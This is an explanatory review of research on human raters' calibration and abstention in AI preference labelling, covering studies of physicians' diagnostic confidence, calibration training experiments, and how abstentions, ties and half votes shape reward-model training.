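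An earlier study used many more cases and had more favourable results. In *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?*, Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) wrote detailed summaries of 36 difficult cases and gave nine to each of 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists. They measured confidence by asking how likely each participant was to seek help with the diagnosis, which is almost the same question a rater faces. They counted a participant as right if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere on the participant's list.

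Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005) reports that students, residents and faculty together diagnosed 40% of cases correctly. Residents were right on 44% and faculty on 50%, which puts students at about 26%. Confidence matched correctness in 78% of cases for students, 63% for residents and 64% for faculty. We can use these figures and the share of mismatches due to overconfidence to estimate roughly what would have happened if everyone had escalated whenever they said they would seek help.

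| Per 100 cases | Students | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 26 | 44 | 50 |
| Cases escalated | 85 | 63 | 60 |
| Errors escalated | 69 | 41 | 37 |
| Errors kept | 5 or 6 | 15 | 13 |
| Accuracy on the cases kept | about 63% | 59% | 68% |

Faculty and residents would have escalated about three quarters of the cases they got wrong, and students more than nine in ten. That is far better than Meyer and colleagues' results suggest. Easier cases may explain part of the difference, since these doctors were right much more often than those in the 2013 study were on its hard cases. They also all worked or trained at academic medical centres, and they had to say what they would do rather than how sure they felt.

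But faculty would also have escalated 23 of the 50 cases they had got right, and nearly a third of the diagnoses they kept would still have been wrong. Using the costs from the escalation example, the project would lose 500 if a faculty member answered all 100 cases and 280 if they escalated when in doubt. It would lose 250 if every case went to an expert who is right 95% of the time, though such an expert may not exist for cases this hard. The doctors' doubts were informative, but not enough for the project to trust the diagnoses they kept. Friedman and colleagues similarly concluded that support systems for doctors can't rely only on doctors' own sense of when they need support.

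The students' 78%, like AUC, needs to be corrected for accuracy. A student who sought help every time would have matched on about 74% of cases without any insight, because most of the diagnoses were wrong. Friedman and colleagues corrected for this with kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, from zero (none) to one (perfect). Kappa was 0.35 for students, 0.23 for residents and 0.29 for faculty, so the students' lead largely disappears.

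Unnecessary escalation can do harm as well as cost money. Charles Friedman told Today's Hospitalist that a doctor who seeks advice about a correct diagnosis may receive information that leads them to abandon it.

Specialists also seem to have trouble telling when they are wrong. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, rheumatologists gave themselves an average 61% chance of being right when the true diagnosis was among their top three, and 55% when it was not. That is a small difference to base an escalation rule on. Rheumatologists with more years of experience were no more likely to make the right diagnosis.

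### The Dunning-Kruger effect

A popular explanation for overconfidence is that the least skilled people are the least able to see their own mistakes. Justin Kruger and David Dunning made this claim in 1999, after testing people on logic, grammar and humour. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), low scorers greatly overestimated how well they had done compared with others, while high scorers slightly underestimated it. Kruger and Dunning argued that recognising a good answer takes the same skills as producing one. If so, the raters who most need to escalate would fail to do so.

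Critics reply that much of this pattern would appear even if self-knowledge had nothing to do with skill. General optimism could produce some of it. Suppose everyone believes they are better than 65% of other people. The bottom quarter, who on average are better than about 12%, will overestimate their rank by more than 50 points. The top quarter, who on average are better than about 88%, will underestimate theirs by more than 20. The graph will resemble Kruger and Dunning's, though nobody in the example has more insight than anybody else.

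Chance could also produce some of the overconfidence seen in low scorers. Suppose 100 people each have a 60% chance of getting any question right, know this, and predict that they will get 12 out of 20. By luck, the bottom quarter will average about 9 and look overconfident, and the top quarter will average about 15 and look underconfident, although all 100 were right about their own ability. This is regression to the mean. A very low score is usually partly bad luck, so an accurate estimate of ability will be closer to the average. Researchers can remove this effect by sorting people on one test and comparing their estimates with their results on another, but any general tendency to overestimate would remain.

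The hard-easy effect is a further complication, because the same test is harder for a less skilled person. If everyone adjusts too little for difficulty, the least skilled will be the most overconfident, even if they are no worse than others at recognizing their mistakes.

Part of Kruger and Dunning's claim still holds. People with little knowledge of a subject can't sort their right answers from their wrong ones very well, as the ceiling on AUC shows. But to decide whether to escalate, a rater may only need to recognise that a subject is beyond them, and doesn't need to rank themselves against other people. Friedman's medical students did this quite well, and he explained that the cases were too hard for them and they knew it. They had perhaps learned enough medicine to know what they were missing, whereas the people judging children's sketches had nothing to warn them. A rater comparing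 two fluent answers in an unfamiliar field could be in either position.

### What is known about raters

Crowd workers are more often right when they are more confident, at least on simple tasks. In Fügener and colleagues' photograph experiment, workers were twice as accurate on the photographs they kept when their certainty was at the highest level as when it was at the lowest. Most "don't know" answers to factual survey questions also seem to come from people who know little about the answer.

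People who doubted their answers did not reliably act on that doubt, though. Fügener's workers kept some photographs instead of handing them to the program, even at the three lower levels of certainty. At those levels they were right less often than the program was on average, and its right answers would have paid them just as well. The program may have done worse than usual on those photographs, but the workers had no way of knowing that. Similarly, Meyer and colleagues' doctors were slightly less confident on the hard cases but generally asked for no more tests or consultations than on the easier ones. A project that wants raters to escalate may therefore do better to ask how confident they are and apply the cut-off itself.

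Judging a page of argument is very different from naming the object in a photograph. A 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, which Koch reviews, provides some evidence on judging text. In its experiments with 301 people, longer explanations from an AI model made them more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

If polish makes raters both prefer an answer and feel sure about it, they can be more confident when they are wrong. Take the earlier example of raters who are right on 75% of ordinary comparisons but only 25% of the three in ten that contain a polished mistake. Suppose they report 70% confidence on the ordinary comparisons and 85% on those with a polished mistake. If the project keeps only verdicts given at 80% confidence or more, accuracy drops from 60% to 25%. The raters' AUC is 0.28, so the abstention rule discards the verdicts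 that are more likely to be right.

How often this happens in real rating projects is unclear. Google DeepMind's fact-checking study left raters' confidence out of its analysis, and the grades in datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference don't measure confidence. There is even less evidence on experts who compare AI outputs, so any estimate of how well they know their limits has to rely on studies like those of the doctors. Those findings may not apply to raters, because a doctor has to think of the diagnosis, while a rater sees two finished answers. The answers might contain a contradiction that reveals an error or a smooth explanation that hides it.

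### Why some people are well calibrated

Feedback is the most likely reason forecasters do better than doctors. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, then answers the same question again. Expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also learn their results regularly, and they show little or no overconfidence. Doctors often send a patient home and never hear what happened. Meyer told CRICO that, as far as the researchers knew, doctors received no feedback on their diagnostic performance.

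Even doctors who check a patient's record for the correct diagnosis may struggle to find it. A hospital physician interviewed for *Role of Technology in Self-Assessment and Feedback Among Hospitalist Physicians* said that the first notes may not contain it, and that nothing in the record clearly marks the day the doctor worked it out. Another physician said that when things stay unclear, "we'll just have to move on".

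Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent overconfidence. In a 1962 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 28 undergraduates, 23 trainee clinical psychologists and 21 experienced ones looked at 200 men's personality-test profiles and judged whether each man was a psychiatric or a medical patient. All three groups were generally overconfident, and the undergraduates were the most overconfident.

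Meyer and Singh found that doctors at academic centres were better calibrated than others. They conjecture that teaching makes these doctors examine their own reasoning, and that the doctors hear back from specialists sooner. Better-calibrated doctors may also be drawn to academic work. Doctors elsewhere often refer their hardest cases to academic centres, and may then get late or incomplete news of the outcome. Escalation in a rating project could likewise keep raters from learning the answers to the items they found hardest, if nobody sends them the expert's verdict.

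In some ways, it is harder for raters than for doctors to learn when they are wrong. A patient eventually recovers or doesn't, but an ordinary comparison has no known answer that a project could report back. Gold items have known answers, but feedback on them could backfire if most of them are easy. People tend to be underconfident on easy questions, so raters would learn to trust themselves more, and might then do so on hard questions too.

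## Can people be trained to know the limits of their judgement?

The obvious remedy for raters' lack of feedback is to give them practice items with known answers and show them how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Psychologists have tried this training since the 1950s, and it often reduces overconfidence. There is much less evidence that it helps people tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which abstention requires.

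### Feedback on calibration

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after every session. According to *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000), the feedback included a personal calibration curve, which an experimenter went through with each person for five to ten minutes. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before training.

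Such a quick improvement suggests that people learned something simple. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) proposed that participants had learned to adjust the numbers they reported. Someone who finds out that the answers they were 90% sure of are right 75% of the time can start saying 75% without learning anything new about which answers are wrong.

A follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), supports this reading. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the 24 people they had trained, between three months and a year later, on 500 questions about populations, distances and dates. They compared this group with 12 untrained people and eight experts, who were calibration researchers (including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff) and their assistants. The sensitivity figure in the table is the drop in average confidence from the easier half of the questions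 to the harder half, divided by the drop in accuracy. A score of one means that confidence fell as much as accuracy did.

| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average overconfidence, in points | +6 | −3 | −7 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

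The trained group had learned to be careful about claiming certainty, and the lesson seems to have lasted. But they were no more sensitive to difficulty than people with no training. Accuracy across all participants was about 24 points lower on the harder questions, so a score of 0.30 means that confidence fell by only about 7 points.

Even the improvement in calibration may be partly luck. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimate that the trained group would be best calibrated on a test where they got 63% right, and their score on this test happened to be close to that. The group was underconfident on easier questions. The experts had read about overconfidence and overcorrected for it. They were the most sensitive to difficulty, which is encouraging, but there were only eight of them and they also knew more of the answers.

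Later studies tried to make the training easier to deliver, with mixed results. Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023), in *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, replaced the experimenter with automated personal feedback. People who received it became less confident than a control group when predicting baseball games and whether players would go bust at a version of blackjack, but the researchers report better overall calibration only for blackjack. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more demanding training in their app modestly improved calibration and accuracy, though they describe the study as exploratory.

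Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, found no benefit in two much larger experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Their feedback came from a scoring rule, a formula that turns a person's confidence and the right answer into points. People can tell from a low score that something went wrong, but not necessarily what to change. If that is why the training failed, raters probably won't learn much about their limits from a bonus for honest skipping either, even if it gives them a good reason to use what they already know.

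The most encouraging results come from a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which thousands of people predicted hundreds of events over three years. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, and they were overconfident by only about three points. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to training, which helped. But we can't attribute the whole tournament's good calibration to training alone, because the organisers also designed the questions and teams to improve the forecasts.

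### Feedback and subject teaching do different things

Stone and Opel compared feedback with teaching by giving one group feedback on their own performance, such as whether they had been overconfident, and teaching another group about the subject. Both groups worked on art history, so a difference between tasks couldn't explain the results. Feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination (another name for resolution). Teaching improved discrimination but made people more overconfident.

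Stone and Opel review an earlier experiment in which people forecast football games and received feedback on their discrimination. The participants did not improve on any measure. That isn't very surprising, because a person can learn that their doubts are uninformative without learning which answers they should have doubted.

A short course in cardiology could help raters notice which cardiology answers are doubtful, but it might also lead them to judge answers they should still escalate or decline to judge. A project that teaches raters a subject would also need to give them feedback on their confidence.

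### Training metacognition

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, tried directly to improve how well people judge their own accuracy. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two images, chose the brighter one and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The software kept adjusting the brightness to hold everyone at about 75% accuracy, so better self-knowledge could not simply come from getting better at the task.

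After a first session with no feedback, people completed eight training sessions of 270 trials each. The 29 people in the experimental group earned points when their confidence matched their accuracy, while the 32 in the control group earned points for handling harder images. In a final session without feedback, the experimental group had better calibration scores, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of image and to a memory test they had not trained on. Their metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, also rose, but it was unclear whether this gain carried over to memory.

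In *Metacognitive Improvement*, Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) found that efficiency did not rise significantly more in the experimental group than in the control group between the first and last training sessions. Confidence and efficiency both jumped at the start of the first session, before much training could have happened, and the researchers suspected that the points system was the cause. Participants had learned that a rating of 1 meant "very low confidence", which a person choosing between two images would naturally use for a guess, with a 50% chance of being right. The scoring rule, which gave each answer one point minus its squared error, treated that rating as certainty of being wrong.

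This is what someone with 75% accuracy would score on average by giving the same rating every time:

| Rating | Probability assigned by the scoring rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | 0% | 0.25 |
| 2 (low) | 33% | 0.64 |
| 3 (high) | 67% | 0.81 |
| 4 (very high) | 100% | 0.75 |

A person could therefore raise their score from 0.64 to 0.81 by choosing "high" instead of "low" on every trial, with no insight into any of the trials.

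Carpenter and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They simulated people who only became more confident, and found that calibration scores rose but efficiency fell. Rouy and colleagues reply that the new scale could still have raised measured efficiency, because people may find it easier to use two ratings consistently than four.

They then repeated the training with a scale from 50% to 100% and rewards in every session. Efficiency did not improve, and the data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one. This is only moderate evidence, from 18 people compared with the original study's control group, and efficiency may already have been too high in the first session to improve much.

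Other kinds of training may still work. *Cognitive training increases sensitivity to internal uncertainty during decision-making* reports a gain from three sessions in which people reproduced the direction of moving dots. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* finds that metacognitive efficiency is partly shared between kinds of task and partly specific to each, so some carry-over is plausible. But judging brightness or moving dots is very different from judging two pages of legal argument.

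### Considering the opposite and betting

A project could also prompt raters to reconsider each item, rather than try to change their general habits. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared three such interventions with a control group. In the main task, 241 participants each made 20 predictions of a person's income from a profile.

- **Consider the opposite:** 57 people had to say which features of the profile pointed the other way, and what the likeliest reason would be if they were wrong, before stating their confidence.
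- **Betting:** 67 people could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction, with 200 coins worth a dollar.
- **Feedback:** 55 people first made 20 extra predictions. They saw the right answer and whether they had been over- or underconfident after each one, and a calibration curve at the end.

All three groups made more accurate predictions than the control group, but only feedback and considering the opposite improved calibration. Betting may not have improved it because the stakes were too low, as the largest possible bet was worth five cents. People found considering the opposite more mentally demanding than the other conditions. The control group had the worst calibration but rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the feedback and consider-the-opposite groups rated theirs.

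Because of the hard-easy effect, some of the improvement in calibration may have come from the improvement in accuracy. More importantly for abstention, none of the interventions significantly reduced the share of predictions that were confident but wrong, although betting and considering the opposite showed a trend in that direction.

Ma and colleagues then tested feedback with 117 people who also received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. People who got the feedback rejected correct advice less often than the control group, but accepted wrong advice about as often. They more often chose the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and led to more errors when it wasn't. Both experiments took about 20 minutes, so they don't show whether the effects last.

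### Learning from an AI that understates its confidence

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether people could learn calibration by watching an AI. In the study, 300 novices recruited online judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Half the images showed blasts.

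Participants first judged 100 images and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction instead. Finally, they judged 180 images with no help or feedback, for a chance at a $4 bonus that depended on how good their probabilities were. Participants knew the AI was right on about 94% of images. A third of them saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another third saw a corrected version that was equally accurate but much more certain, with probabilities of at most 10% or at least 90% on over 80% of images. The rest saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

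Calibration error here is the miscalibration term in Murphy's formula, so zero is perfect.

| What participants saw | The AI's calibration error | Participants' error before | Participants' error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Corrected, more certain probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | about the same |
| Categories only | not applicable | 0.067 | about the same |

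Only the badly calibrated AI, which was too cautious, improved people's calibration. This seems to be because the participants were right on only about 70% of images, yet almost half of their first answers were as extreme as 10% or 90%. An AI that is right 94% of the time should be very sure of most answers, so the well-calibrated version expressed more certainty than the participants' accuracy justified. The cautious version's certainty happened to be closer to what a novice's performance justified. It was cautious because its developers had trained it on the averaged probability judgements of skilled annotators.

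In the curves that Hegeman and colleagues fitted to the answers, an average participant who gave a 90% probability before seeing the cautious AI was right about 65% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was about 77%, so participants were still overconfident, but much less so.

However, they did not learn which cells to be less sure about. Accuracy rose by three or four points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The researchers also used the fitted curves to correct each person's answers, from both before and after seeing the AI, for their overall tendency to be too sure. This correction would cancel any improvement that came only from pulling all their probabilities towards 50%, but some improvement would remain if they had learned to recognise hard images. The remaining improvement was tiny, and no greater for people who had seen probabilities than for those who had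 seen only categories.

The same approach could backfire with raters who are already too cautious, who would presumably need a more certain example. Hegeman and colleagues suggest adapting the display to each learner. They add that their result doesn't justify secretly misreporting an AI's confidence, and that its true figures should remain available. They tested people in a single session on one visual task, so it is unknown whether the habit lasts or carries over to judging text.

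### Why better calibration may not improve abstention

Suppose a chemist and an economist each judge 100 comparisons. Each says they are 95% sure on 50 of them and 85% sure on the other 50, and each is right on 70 of the 100. They are then trained to lower every confidence rating by 20 points. The project's rule is to abstain when confidence is below 75%.

| | Chemist | Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 50 with higher confidence | 40 | 35 |
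| Right on the 50 with lower confidence | 30 | 35 |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy, before training | 20 points | 20 points |
| The same gap after training | 5 points | 5 points |
| Accuracy of verdicts kept, before training | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of verdicts kept, after training | 80% | 70% |

The training improves both raters' calibration by the same amount, but only the chemist abstains on a larger share of the comparisons they would get wrong than of those they would get right. With the costs from the earlier escalation example, training would lower the cost of the chemist's 100 comparisons from 300 to 225. The economist's would cost 275 after training, so the project would do better to send them all to an expert for 250.

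The chemist didn't need training for this, either. Lowering every rating by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, so the project could have kept the original ratings and moved the cut-off to 90%. It could also have corrected the ratings itself, as the blood-cell AI's developers corrected their annotators' probabilities before training the AI on them. Calibration training is most useful when raters have to apply the cut-off themselves, or when a project has too few gold items to correct each person's ratings.

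Rewarding raters for calibration alone would also be a mistake. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, point out that a forecaster can always make their calibration error as small as they like, so a good score doesn't prove expertise. Rater A from the first section, for example, would get a perfect score. Foster and Hart recommend using the average squared error instead, because it also rewards people for sorting likely cases from unlikely ones.

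### What a programme for raters would contain

A training programme would centre on scored practice with comparisons from each subject a rater works on. Raters would give a verdict and a confidence rating, then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. They should also see whether the items they wanted to escalate were the ones they got wrong. Practice items need to be about as hard as the real work.

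This training would be expensive. Hegeman and colleagues note that it often takes 100 or more answers to estimate how miscalibrated a person is. At the ten minutes per comparison that WebGPT's contractors needed, one 200-item session like those in the 1980 training would take about 33 hours and cover only one subject area. A cheaper version could use shorter items, or give detailed feedback only in the areas where a rater does most of their work. For the few comparisons where a mistake could do serious harm, the form could include a prompt to consider the opposite before answering.

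Practice sets could also include items that the rater cannot answer. For example, two answers might differ only on a fact that nobody can check from the material provided, so "cannot judge" is the right response. But raters might learn to spot these as trick questions. It would be more realistic to use comparisons that specialists reliably get right and people outside the field get right only half the time. A generalist who gives confident verdicts on many of these is overconfident, which their score on ordinary items might not reveal. The set would still need plenty of items within the rater's ability, or raters could pass by abstaining on everything.

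The third part is feedback on real escalations. When a rater passes an item on, the project could record their best guess and later show them the expert's verdict and reasons. If the guesses are usually right, the rater is escalating too much. The reasons could also teach the rater about the subject, and that kind of help improved discrimination in Stone and Opel's experiment. But this feedback would cover only the items raters doubted, so the project would also have to send experts a random sample of the verdicts raters felt sure about.

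The experiments on trivia, income prediction and art history show that scored practice can reduce overconfidence and that teaching a subject can improve discrimination. They did not test practice with unanswerable items or feedback on escalations, and their participants were not comparing AI outputs.

A project could test the whole programme by giving two groups of raters the same practice items and correct answers, but giving only one group the feedback on confidence and escalation. It should then have both groups escalate the same share of a new set of comparisons and count the errors in the verdicts they didn't escalate, so that a general loss of confidence isn't mistaken for better judgement. It should repeat the test some months later, with at least one subject that wasn't in the training.

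## What abstentions do to the reward model

When a rater abstains and nobody else rates the item, the project has to decide how to handle the missing label. It can leave the comparison out of the training data, record half a vote for each output, or ask the rater for a best guess and give that guess less weight. The same raters can produce quite different reward models depending on this choice and on which of them abstained.

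### Three ways to record an abstention

A project trains a reward model by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's scores predict the raters' verdicts. Let d be the gap between the scores of outputs A and B, and let P be the chance of a verdict for A that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for that gap. Let μ be the recorded verdict, 1 for A and 0 for B. The cross-entropy loss on one comparison is

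loss = −μ log P − (1 − μ) log(1 − P)

When a verdict favours A, only the first term remains, and it shrinks as P approaches 1. The slope of the loss with respect to d is P − μ, so a verdict for A pushes the gap up by 1 − P and a verdict for B pushes it down by P. These pushes balance when P equals the average recorded verdict. If 90 out of 100 verdicts favour A, the gap settles at log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

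Projects often collect only one verdict per comparison. The reward model then averages verdicts across similar comparisons, because its scores have to fit all of them at once.

If the project drops an abstention, the comparison adds nothing to the loss, and the average covers only the people who answered. If it records half a vote each way, μ is 0.5, which pulls the gap between the two outputs' rewards towards zero, whichever is higher. If it asks for a guess and multiplies that comparison's loss by a weight w, w = 1 counts the guess as an ordinary verdict and w = 0 is the same as dropping it.

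*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) already treated a tie differently from an inability to judge. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari players using people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. A person could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they were unable to compare them. The researchers recorded a tie as an even split between the two clips and left pairs that the person couldn't compare out of the database. The later Uni-RLHF system used a single "equal" button for both cases, so its data didn't distinguish them.

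Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted chance of a verdict for A from P to 0.9P + 0.05. Every verdict then has a predicted chance of at least 5%, so a slip on an obvious comparison does less damage. When A leads by 5, a mistaken verdict for B adds 5.0 to the ordinary loss but only 2.9 to the adjusted one. But the same 10% applies to every comparison. A crowd that guesses on half of its physics comparisons and hardly any of its poetry comparisons would need a separate rate for each subject.

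### What half votes do to the scores

Suppose 90% of informed raters prefer A, but half of all raters know nothing about the subject and abstain.

| What the project does with the abstentions | Share recorded for A | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 90% | 2.20 |
| Records half a vote each way | 70% | 0.85 |
| Asks for guesses and counts them fully | 70% on average | 0.85 |
| Asks for guesses and gives them a weight of 0.2 | 83% | 1.61 |

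The 70% comes from 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5. On average, half votes give the same result as making everyone answer and having the half who don't know guess at random. They remove the noise from those guesses but still pull the result toward 50%. A project that adds an abstention button but records each press as a tie loses most of the information the button could have provided.

Smaller gaps can change the order of the outputs, because raters abstain more on some subjects than on others and the gaps shrink unequally. If every gap shrank equally, the order would stay the same. Suppose getting a drug dose right is worth 2.20 points when the project drops abstentions and 0.85 when it records them as half votes. A friendly tone, which every rater feels able to judge, is worth 1.5 either way. If the points add up, a dry answer with the right dose scores 0.70 higher than a friendly answer with the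 wrong one under the first policy and 0.65 lower under the second.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) show that half votes do no harm provided that the average recorded verdict equals the share of the population that prefers A. Suppose 80% of people would choose A and 20% would choose B if they had to pick. If 40% call it a tie, half of them people who would have chosen A and half people who would have chosen B, the other 60% choose A. The average is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the reward model learns the same gap as before.

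Whether abstentions meet this condition depends on whose preference the project wants to learn. In the table, 70% is a good estimate of what the whole crowd would have chosen, guesses included. The crowd's choice may be the correct target for a question on which everyone has a right to a say. But 70% is a poor estimate of what informed people prefer, which is what matters for a question about a drug dose.

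Half votes can also outweigh the verdicts of the specialists to whom comparisons are escalated. If ten specialists are each right 90% of the time and the project keeps 90 half votes from abstainers alongside their verdicts, the right answer's share is only 54% and the reward gap is 0.16. A specialist's verdict therefore has to replace the abstention that led to it.

### Formulas with room for ties

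The Bradley-Terry formula gives no probability to a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use a formula from 1967 that does. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper reasoned that some judges can't perceive small differences, so they introduced a threshold, α, that a lead has to exceed before a judge will declare a winner:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − α)))

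P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + α))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, or about 1.10, so that equally good outputs tie half the time. With a gap of 2.20 in A's favor, A wins 75% of the time, B wins 4%, and they tie 21%.

Recording abstentions as ties distorts this formula's results too, because the formula treats a tie as evidence that the outputs are close, and an abstention doesn't show that. With 45 verdicts for A, 5 for B and 50 abstentions recorded as ties, the fitted gap is 1.0, compared with 3.2 if the project leaves the abstentions out.

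Giving each rater a separate threshold for each subject would help. A history teacher comparing cardiology answers has a very high threshold. When the current gap is 2, a tie from someone with a threshold of 1.1 pulls the gap towards zero with a force of 0.67, in the units of the slope above, compared with 0.05 for someone with a threshold of 5. The pull disappears as the threshold rises, so a tie from someone who can't perceive any difference has the same effect as a dropped comparison. But a team would have to estimate all those thresholds, and an abstention button provides much of the same information directly.

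Experiments mostly show that honest ties are safe to use. Chen and colleagues worked with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On two translation tasks and one summarisation task, adding nearly equal pairs made the trained models worse when each pair had a forced winner, but not when the pairs were marked as ties and the formula allowed for them.

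Liu, Pan and colleagues varied the share of ties in a training set of 32,768 comparisons. Increasing the share from zero to 75% raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 92.2% to 92.7% for one model and from 93.6% to 95.2% for another. When every training comparison was a tie, accuracy fell to 34% and 48%, because a reward model can fit every label by giving all outputs the same score. *RENEW* (2026) compared dropping ties with recording them as half votes in three puzzle environments and found small differences that didn't consistently favor either method.

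In all these experiments, the ties came from an automatic measure or another model's scores, and the outputs really were equal or close. The experiments don't show what happens when one output contains a dangerous mistake that the rater can't see.

Dropping every tie also causes problems. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on training video generators, reports that a standard Bradley-Terry reward model often gives the two items in a tied pair quite different scores. Ties therefore belong in the training data and abstentions mostly don't, so a project needs to be able to tell them apart. The rating form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had one button for ties and another for "Both bad / cannot judge". The second button mixed verdicts that both answers were wrong, which are useful information about the answers, with admissions that the rater couldn't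 tell, and nobody could separate the two afterwards.

### Who abstains decides the result

So far we have assumed that abstainers would otherwise have guessed at random. In the earlier crowd, however, 40% of raters are competent and choose the right answer 90% of the time, while the other 60% are swayed by a confident tone and choose the wrong answer 80% of the time. If everyone answers, the right answer gets 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48% of the votes and narrowly loses.

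| Who abstains | Right answer's share if the project drops abstentions | Share if it records half votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 48% | 48% |
| Half of the misled raters | 60% | 57% |
| Half of the competent raters | 37.5% | 40% |
| Half of each group | 48% | 49% |

In the second row, competent raters who vote for the right answer still make up 0.36 of the original crowd, and the remaining misled raters who vote for it make up 0.06. Together they are 0.42 out of the 0.70 who voted, or 60%. In the third row, the right answer gets 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30 out of 0.80, or 37.5%.

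Dropping abstentions raises the right answer's share of the vote when the abstainers would have been right less often than the crowd as a whole. Counting each abstention as half a vote for each answer raises that share only when the abstainers would have been right less than half the time. It never changes which answer is ahead, because it adds equally to both sides.

Here the right answer can win if the misled raters abstain only slightly more often than the competent ones. If no competent rater abstains, the right answer takes the lead once 11% of the misled raters do. If both groups abstain at the same rate, the wrong answer still wins and the project collects fewer verdicts.

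The third row is worth worrying about because a specialist may notice a complication and hesitate, while a layperson sees a clear explanation and feels sure. The faculty doctors in Friedman and colleagues' study would have sought help on nearly half of the cases they had diagnosed correctly. A manager can't detect the problem from the overall abstention rate, which is 30% in the helpful case and 20% in the harmful one. The manager has to know how accurate the abstainers would have been, which means collecting their best guesses on some gold items.

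### What happened when projects filtered or weighted verdicts

The best-known evidence for keeping doubtful verdicts comes from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Raters were paid by the hour and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. For each rater, the team found the confidence level above which verdicts were expected to match the researchers' 80% of the time.

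Leaving out the verdicts below that level made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training than high-confidence ones, but they were "still better to include than to omit". Leaving out the workers who agreed least with others didn't help either. The paper doesn't report how much accuracy was lost by filtering, but doubling the amount of data raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, which suggests the loss was modest.

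This is fair evidence against discarding every hesitant verdict. It is weaker evidence about people who are out of their depth, because Stiennon and colleagues chose forums that the general public could understand, and about two thirds of the posts were about relationships. A rater who hesitated there was probably looking at a close call. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on one set of summaries. Verdicts on close calls are useful to a reward model even when they conflict, because a near-even split trains it to predict a small gap in quality.

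Filtering helped with AI labellers. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, accuracy was highest with only the small model's most confident labels and fell steadily as less confident ones were added. The two results are compatible, because whether to keep doubtful labels depends on how often they are wrong and whether they are wrong in the same direction. The summary labels a person doubts may differ from the labels a small model doubts in both respects.

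Weighting comparisons is a compromise between keeping and dropping them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) scaled each comparison's loss by how strongly the rater preferred the winner, and the resulting model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 91.5 with the ordinary loss. But strength of preference isn't confidence, and a rater misled by a polished answer may report a strong preference for it. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) instead learns how much weight to give each training example, and reports that this works on human preference data. This avoids relying on raters' self-reports, but it needs a target dataset, which someone competent has to label for specialist subjects.

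A project could also put the rater's confidence into the label itself, so that a rater who is 60% sure of A contributes μ = 0.6 instead of a full vote with a low weight. If no other data bears on the pair, training on a full vote keeps widening the reward gap however small the weight, while training on a label of 0.6 stops widening it at 0.41.

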